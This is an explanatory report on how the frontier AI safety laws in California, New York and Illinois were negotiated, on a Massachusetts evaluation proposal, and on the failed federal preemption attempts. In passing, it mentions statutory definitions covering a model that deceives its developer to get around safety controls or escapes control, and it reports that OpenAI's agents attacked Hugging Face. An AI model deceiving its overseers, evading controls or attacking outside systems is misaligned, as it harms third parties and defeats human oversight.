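Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's wording. Both laws make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires an outside audit. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which may have helped a little. A better explanation for both laws is that the final texts required little beyond what large developers were already doing.

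### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a foundation model. The most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect unreleased models from theft. They must follow the framework they publish, but the state does not decide what a good one contains. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months.

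A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to warn the relevant authority if somebody is in imminent danger. Most incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, count as critical only if they result in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

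The law forbids developers from punishing employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the full duties. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a few basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

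| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developer must follow its own framework |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | Left out |
| **Third-party audit** | Every year from 2026 | Left out; developer describes its use of outside assessors |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
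| **Penalties** | Up to 10% of training computing costs, then 30%, mostly after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million, with no harm needed |
| **Oversight body** | Board approves binding audit rules and new thresholds | Left out; a state department advises the legislature |
| **Cloud companies** | Must check the identity of large customers | Left out |

SB 53 is stricter in one way, because the state can fine a company for having no framework or lying about it before anything goes wrong. Anthropic had proposed this in 2024. SB 53 also includes most of the changes that Anthropic requested and Wiener refused that year. It allows 15 days for incident reports, drops the identity checks and the catch-all harm clause, and excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It protects employees but not contractors. Other companies had also wanted some of these changes, so their inclusion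 doesn't prove that Anthropic caused them, but the changes help explain why the company was less hesitant the second time.

### How the audit requirement came and went

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May 2025. On 17 June, the experts Newsom had appointed after his veto published a report recommending a "trust but verify" approach of transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessment. Wiener then added to the bill the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

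On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement that independent auditors check every year whether a developer was following its own safety plan. The committee quoted the experts at length and compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams. It accepted that few qualified auditors existed, so the requirement would start only in 2030. The committee also added a $100 million revenue threshold, which came from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

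By 5 September legislators had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made assessments of internally used models confidential and taken away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

It is hard to find out who asked for each change, and the legislature refused to release the correspondence. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributed the changes collectively to "opposition concerns". Encode, a youth-led campaign group and one of the bill's sponsors, told a hearing that they came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*,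 2025). Wiener's spokesman gave a similar account in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, and also named technology companies, safety experts and academics.

In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to the special whistleblower rules, the disclosure of sensitive information and the size of the penalties. Legislators had made concessions on all three, but smaller ones than the groups wanted.

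The higher revenue threshold was probably not their idea, since they complained that the bill left out dangerous models from small companies. They cited China's DeepSeek and the expert report's warning against thresholds based on a company's size. Start-ups and their investors had more to gain from the higher threshold.

No public document shows who had the audits removed. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee had added them despite objections from technology companies. A possible shortage of auditors was a good argument against requiring audits in 2026, but a much weaker one against requiring them in 2030, and legislators could have postponed the date again if the auditors were not ready. The negotiations therefore explain the deletion better than the arguments against audits do.

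### Where the companies stood on SB 53

On 11 August, before the last amendments, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), did not name SB 53. He argued that states could not do the kind of testing that federal and European bodies could. This was a poor argument against SB 53's audits, because private auditors would have done them.

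Under Lehane's proposal, signing the EU code would have been enough, whether or not the company followed it. The final law includes a much narrower version, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to California's. Neither a voluntary agreement with a federal agency nor the EU code would seem to qualify.

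Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It wanted future laws to require more detail about testing and to let regulators update the rules, but it did not ask legislators to restore the audits. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, so it may have influenced the bill well before endorsing it.

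After the legislature passed SB 53, Meta said that the bill could be better but was a step in the right direction. The Future of Life Institute records no public stance on the bill from Meta, OpenAI or xAI. At the September hearing, the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he said he could not speak for them.

Most of the opposition came from trade associations. The three that signed the joint letter took the position "oppose unless amended", while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Venture capital firms also opposed it, as *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reported. According to the Senate Rules Committee (2025), Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the bill's threshold was for revenue.

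OpenAI later changed its position and asked California for more regulation in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attack also exposed a weakness in the 2025 amendments to SB 53. The July version counted a loss of control that damaged property as a reportable incident, but the final law counts one only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the clause on deceptive models, but probably not as a loss of control.

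### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. An early version required independent audits, and California's privacy committee cited it in July as a reason to add its own audit requirement. But accounts of the bill that reached Governor Hochul do not mention audits among the provisions she wanted to delete. New York's legislators had probably removed the requirement before passing the bill, in which case California's committee was citing a provision that was no longer in it.

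A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and meanwhile negotiate "chapter amendments", which legislators promise to pass after the governor signs. Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. In December she proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, almost word for word.

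| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | Version agreed with Hochul, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers with the main duties** | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| **Incidents to report** | Evidence of increased risk is enough | Mostly after harm, as in California |
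| **Deadline** | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and won a higher penalty for repeat violations than Hochul had first offered. The state would also get a new office to receive companies' reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But the deadline became much less useful because developers would usually have to report only after somebody had been hurt. The original bill would have required them to report stolen model weights while there was still time to prevent harm.

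The opposition was well funded. American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also focused their lobbying in the state on bills like RAISE, Bloomberg Government reported in *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). A super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, then a candidate for Congress.

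Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Both sides had raised money for her, including about $250,000 at an event that Bores co-hosted, so donations alone don't explain why she chose the weaker text.

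Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the state, preferred some of RAISE's language to California's. If they are right, Hochul's proposal followed California's law more closely than one of the main lobbies wanted, and she was not simply adopting that group's requests. A finished law from another Democratic state gave her a text that was easy to defend and that the companies already had to obey. After she signed, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the New York law's alignment with California's for reducing "patchwork policy".

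### Did Anthropic's support matter, or did the bills require little?

California's legislators had already passed a safety bill, SB 1047, without Anthropic's full support. The company fully endorsed SB 53, but the Senate vote was nearly the same, at 29–8 compared with 29–9 for SB 1047, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly's majority grew from 49–15 to 59–7, but SB 53 was also much milder. New York's legislature passed the stronger version of RAISE although no major developer had endorsed it and Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, had criticised it.

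Anthropic's endorsement could have mattered more to Newsom, because he could point to a leading California company that wanted the law. But his press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), does not mention Anthropic. It quotes Wiener and the three leaders of the expert group, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their approval probably gave Newsom a better defense against criticism than Anthropic's endorsement did, because he had said SB 1047 lacked a scientific basis.

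The expert report does not fully explain SB 53, which departs from it on audits and on thresholds based on company size. The departure on audits suited large developers, and the one on thresholds suited start-ups. Newsom's experts helped make a law possible, but companies' objections seem to have limited what it could contain.

There is plenty of evidence that SB 53 required little. According to the law's own text, the major developers already publish safety frameworks. Its sponsors called the duties on large companies "minimal" compared with what those companies did voluntarily, and *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm. The sponsors and Wiener's office wanted the bill signed, so they had reason to play down its burden. But the largest developers' behaviour supports their description. Google, Meta and OpenAI had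 all fought SB 1047 under their own names, and none appears on the committee's list of SB 53's opponents. They may also have stayed off that list because they expected Congress to override the law.

New York's final text added even less to developers' obligations, because California already imposed most of the same duties on the same companies. But it would give New York's attorney general the power to punish violations, so one of Lapowsky's sources went too far in seeing little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill.

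The second explanation for why the bills passed fits the record better, but a law that requires what companies already do can still be useful. Anthropic argued that competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes, and under SB 53 a large developer that stops publishing a framework breaks the law.

The two explanations also overlap. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after legislators removed the audit requirement, so the bill's modest demands may have helped win the endorsement. Neither state had a bill that combined demanding duties with a leading developer's full support, so these two laws cannot show how much that support would help a stricter bill pass.

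## How did outside audits become law in Illinois after failing in two other states?

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, and Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Similar requirements had been dropped from the California and New York bills. OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois in April, but by the end of May both had endorsed SB 315. Their agreement probably helped, although the bill passed so easily that it might have passed without it. The audit is also modest, because it checks whether a company follows safety rules it writes itself. When the Massachusetts Senate voted for outside evaluations of the models themselves, the two companies disagreed again.

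### A liability shield and two safety bills

Senator Bill Cunningham presented SB 3444 at a hearing on 9 April. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". It would have given developers a liability shield for critical harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the text of the bill, defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

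To earn the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release. It would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU code's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI's influence on this text is unusually easy to see, because the company's Chris Lehane had proposed almost the same two routes to Newsom in 2025.

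Under the shield, a careless developer might have owed nothing for a disaster that killed 100 people, even though ordinary liability law would still have applied to one that killed 99.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticised the bill. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called its approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. OpenAI responded that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology.

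Anthropic announced in April that it opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly exaggerated the bill's protection, since reckless developers would have remained liable, but it was a fair description for the disasters the bill was meant to address.

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, one of several AI bills from Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen. It would have required large developers to publish and follow a safety plan and to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. Companies with popular chatbots would also have needed a plan to protect children.

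Edly-Allen then used a third bill, SB 315, which had made no progress since April 2025 and still had the placeholder title "BUSINESS-TECH". Four amendments between 11 and 21 May turned it into an AI safety bill. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. SB 3444 went back to a Senate committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page *SB3444*.

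| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Needed only to earn the shield | Required | Required |
| **Dangerous models** | No ban | No use or release if catastrophic risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| **Liability for disasters** | Shield for critical harms | No shield | No shield; existing legal remedies remain |
| **Outside audit** | None | Every year, with the law taking effect in 2027 | Every year from 2028 |
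| **Incident reports** | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty for large developers** | None stated | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Support from developers** | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Why OpenAI changed sides

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". Within a few weeks, OpenAI had gone from supporting a liability shield to supporting a law that leaves existing liability unchanged. It is less clear whether OpenAI has given up on shields altogether, because it did not mention SB 3444 in either of its two long public explanations from July.

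Lehane (2026) gave the first explanation in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, where he called OpenAI's approach "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, used the same phrase in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* and praised the audits as the most significant part of the law.

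Reverse federalism does not explain the reversal very well. It is a reasonable strategy for a company that wants to avoid fifty different sets of rules, but SB 315 did not mirror the California and New York laws, since neither requires an audit. Lehane addressed this difference by listing audits among the core elements that every state should adopt. Lawyers disagree about how uniform the result is. Crowell & Moring thinks the three states have effectively created a national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as another addition to a patchwork.

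OpenAI had also argued for uniformity when it supported the liability shield, SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified for the bill and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Because OpenAI made this argument for both bills, it cannot explain why the company preferred one in April and the other in May.

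A simpler explanation is that the shield was going to fail. Experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass, and after Anthropic's announcement OpenAI could not present it as what frontier developers wanted. Supporting SB 315 instead, the kind of hedging Meckling described, gave OpenAI a better chance of influencing the details. O'Leary wrote that the company had engaged with legislators "as the bill took shape".

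OpenAI may also have wanted a moderate law that it could present to other states as a limit. In his July article, Lehane warned of "policy creep" and said that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A month later, OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois. These later actions fit this explanation well, but they don't prove that OpenAI had the plan in May.

OpenAI's approach also changed in California. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar willingness to negotiate over a law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says the company had opposed that law, although the Future of Life Institute records no public stance from OpenAI.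 The attack on Hugging Face may explain the August request, but it happened in July and so cannot explain what OpenAI did in May.

### What the auditors will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to the same large developers as SB 53, those that exceed both 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's disclosure and planning duties. These include publishing and following a safety framework, reporting on each new frontier model, and sending summaries of the risks from models used internally to the state. The company must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework.

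The audit does not require anyone to test a model. The auditor could object if a framework omitted a subject the law lists, such as cybersecurity, but not if the company set its limits on acceptable risk too high. SB 3261 would have required the auditor to identify any part of a safety plan that was too vague to check. SB 315 has no such clause, so a company has some reason to promise little.

Under the law, an audit firm must have demonstrated competence and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must also give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

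Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. The officials can request access to the report, but the law lets the developer redact that version too. SB 3261 would have let the attorney general inspect the full report, making it much harder for a company to hide an embarrassing finding.

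A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A critical audit does not itself lead to a penalty, but the attorney general could use it as evidence that the company had broken its own framework. The state cannot use an audit to block a model's release.

SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The law does not explain the delay, but one practical reason is that the duty to publish a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so auditors would have little to check before then. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay also gives people about a year and a half to develop the expertise the audits will require. California's legislators had planned to wait until 2030 for the same reason, but later dropped the audit requirement.

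### How far the comparison reaches

Audits offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison among these laws. The provision California considered in July 2025, like the one in Illinois, called for an annual check on whether a large developer followed its own plan. It failed in California, and the similar Illinois provision passed ten months later with more support from developers, though several other things had also changed.

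| | California, 2025 | New York, 2025 | Illinois, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Opposed the bill, according to Constantin | No endorsement | Endorsed the bill with audits |
| **Anthropic** | Endorsed the bill after the audits had gone | Its head of policy criticised the bill | Endorsed the bill with audits |
| **Similar laws already in force or signed** | None | California's | California's and New York's |
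| **Governor** | Administration negotiated over the final text | Replaced most of the text with California's | Signed the legislature's text |

Existing laws are an important part of the explanation. By May 2026, California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so Illinois was adding a check on duties those companies already had. California's legislators had considered an audit requirement in the same bill that created those duties, before any company had to comply with them.

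Politics inside Illinois also helped. The bill had Republican and Democratic sponsors, including the leaders of both parties in the House. Legislators passed it within two weeks of its announcement on 13 May, which left opponents little time to organise. The day after the House vote, ClawdBytes' *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill* (2026) reported that Pritzker had already committed to signing it.

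The governor may be the most important difference. Legislatures in California and New York had passed demanding safety bills over the objections of large companies, but both governors then resisted them. Pritzker was more willing to accept such a bill. At the signing he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). None of the leading developers is based in Illinois, so he also had less reason than Newsom to fear driving them away.

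OpenAI's support could still have made the decision easier for him and for the Republicans who voted yes. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to work towards a "de facto" national standard, and it was hard to call a bill hostile to business when both leading developers wanted it. But the votes were 52 to 5 and 110 to 0, so the bill would probably have passed without OpenAI. The company probably had more influence on the text. SB 315 leaves out the ban on dangerous models and the duties to protect children that were in the bill Anthropic had supported in April.

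Audits became law after OpenAI and Anthropic agreed. In April, when the two companies were divided, neither of their bills had passed. This order of events does not fit the idea that splits among companies produce stricter laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state bills up to June 2026, found that modest bills reflecting what companies already did became law, while the strictest ones failed. The audit makes SB 315 a little stricter than those modest bills, but it is much closer to them than to SB 1047.

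### The dispute over evaluations in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate went further on 24 July, when it passed a $575.4 million economic development bill with AI rules attached, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois and a separate evaluation of the models by outsiders at least every 120 days.

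Senator Rush's amendment from the day before, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), matches press accounts of what the Senate passed. It would require large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks every 180 days. Independent evaluators would then assess for themselves each type of risk and how far the models could automate AI research, and say whether they disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

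The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models as well as its documents. Ryan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The evaluators would publish their own reports, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the audit.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wrote to the negotiating committee and the provision's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, on 18 and 19 August, asking that Massachusetts copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported in September that Google also opposed the AI provisions, while safety groups supported them.

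Donnie Fowler, who heads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison describes the difference well, but somebody might want the second kind of check because a company can follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the framework is weak.

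OpenAI's main practical objection was that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. This objection is fairly weak, since no clause in the amendment makes a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Frequent evaluations would still take up the safety staff's time, which could slow a release. Lehane's point that federal experts have access to classified information is stronger, particularly for biological and nuclear risks. But federal testing could supplement the private evaluators Massachusetts would rely on.

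Finding evaluators is a more serious problem. They must not depend financially on the developer, yet the developer would normally pay them, and very few companies are large enough to need the service. An evaluator with three or four customers would find it hard to be independent of any of them. The amendment requires the attorney general to plan for licensing and pooled funding within a year. The evaluations would start on 1 January 2027, before that plan was ready, whereas Illinois gave its auditors more time and an easier job.

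Anthropic's support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden its rivals. It would have to pay for the same evaluations as OpenAI and Google, and Google could afford them most easily. Anthropic would gain an advantage only if it already did much more of this work than the others, or if customers considered the published reports and Anthropic's were better.

The provision had not become law by 6 December. The House passed its version of the economic development bill on 8 July by 148 votes to 2, without any rules on frontier AI, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Three members of each chamber, including Finegold, have been negotiating since 30 July. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that the legislature's new rules let it vote on the result after the end of July. But the bill dies unless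 both chambers pass it before the session ends on 5 January 2027. In early December, the House's chief negotiator said that legislators might not finish all twelve bills under negotiation, while the Senate's budget chairman was optimistic.

Governor Maura Healey would also have to agree. She did not include the AI rules in her original proposal and has been trying to attract AI companies to the state.

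If the whole bill fails, that will be weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because the two chambers also have to settle housing reforms and a controversial change to a tax rebate law. If the negotiators kept the annual audit and dropped the evaluations, that would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI asked for exactly that in August. But the Senate wanted both and the House had voted for neither, so they might have reached the same compromise without OpenAI's letter.

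## Why has Congress not overridden state AI laws?

Congress could override the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and any that Massachusetts passes, with a single law. Most large AI companies want federal rules to replace state ones, and Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but failed both times. In 2026 the main House bill did not get past committee, and a leaked draft written by Anthropic angered many of the company's allies. Disagreements with Anthropic may have held up a Senate deal in 2026, but they don't explain the 2025 defeats. Republican governors, child-safety groups and the music industry probably did more than any AI developer to protect the state laws that year.

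### Three kinds of preemption

Preemption can leave very different rules in place. The simplest kind, a bare ban, stops states from enforcing their AI laws and puts nothing in their place. A federal ceiling replaces state laws with national rules that no state may exceed. A federal floor also sets national rules but lets states keep or pass stricter ones, as they can with the minimum wage.

Illinois will require an annual audit of AI developers from 2028. If Congress banned state AI laws without setting its own rules, no developer would need an audit. If Congress instead required an audit every two years, the number of audits would halve under a federal ceiling, which would stop states from requiring more. A federal floor would let states require more, so the annual Illinois audit would remain in force.

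The usual argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Many in the industry want preemption for this reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The argument applies well to a bank or retailer that uses AI to make decisions about customers in every state. It applies less well to frontier developers, because the three state safety laws share much of their wording. Preemption would mainly protect these developers from states like Massachusetts that want stricter rules.

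Anthropic prefers national rules too. In October 2025, Amodei wrote that a uniform federal approach was better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. So the companies disagree less about whether to have a national standard than about how strict it must be before states give up their own.

### How the moratorium lost by 99 votes to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

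Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome opposition. But every provision in a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, therefore proposed that only states that stopped enforcing their AI laws could get a share of a new $500 million infrastructure fund.

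Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged senators to pass the moratorium, the *Financial Times* reported that June. Andreessen Horowitz also supported it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to protect developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

Anthropic, by contrast, was lobbying members of Congress to vote against preemption and had irritated White House officials by doing so, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). In June, in a newspaper article quoted by Quartz, Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and argued that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

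Anthropic's opposition to overriding state AI laws is fairly good evidence that it believed in its position. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, so the company had no compliance advantage to protect, and it was annoying a government that other AI companies were trying to please.

It is much less clear whether Anthropic changed any votes. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it. The governors had an interest in defending their states' powers, and Republican senators could not easily dismiss them as opponents of business. Child-safety groups also feared losing state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes.

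Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep the ELVIS Act, a 2024 state law that protects people's voices from AI imitation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed a moratorium that might stop the state from enforcing it. In late June 2025 she and Cruz compromised on a five-year moratorium that would have exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and child-safety advocates warned that companies could use this phrase to attack almost any law.

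Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later, saying it could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then proposed removing the moratorium altogether. On 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with even Cruz voting for removal.

The idea was less unpopular than that margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, so Republicans who liked it gained nothing by voting for it. The outcome depended on a much smaller group of Republicans, most importantly Blackburn.

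A split between industries is therefore more likely to have been decisive than the split among AI companies. The music industry gave Senator Blackburn, a Republican, a local reason to oppose the moratorium. But she withdrew from the compromise even though it offered musicians an exemption, so their interests alone don't explain her decision. The objections about children probably mattered at least as much at the end.

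### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump publicly asked Congress for a single federal standard. Republican governors objected again, as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes. In early December, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill would not include preemption.

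Both attempts to override state AI laws relied on bills that Congress had to pass. This is a sensible way to enact a provision that could not get 60 votes in the Senate by itself. But opponents can defeat the provision without winning the argument about AI, by causing enough trouble over it that party leaders drop it to save the rest of the bill.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree. The order instead directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and put some federal broadband funding at risk for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify the laws it objected to.

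An earlier draft of the order attacked California's SB 53, claiming it rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, and blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Opponents had made the same charge of regulatory capture against SB 1047, and it fits SB 53 even less well.

The administration did less than the order threatened. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the Commerce Department missed its March deadline and that the Federal Trade Commission did not publish the legal guidance Trump had asked for. Republican state legislators also complained to the White House. Axios' *AI+ Government* expected the administration to go after the California and New York safety laws first.

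The clearest result came in Colorado, whose law on discrimination by AI systems was the only one the order named. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it in 2026. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement and that a court blocked the law three days later. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. The administration can evidently help weaken a state law without Congress, but the same approach may not work against frontier safety laws, because Colorado's law dealt with discrimination and many deployers disliked it.

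### From a three-year ban to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. To offer the states something in return, it would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models and undergo a form of third-party audit.

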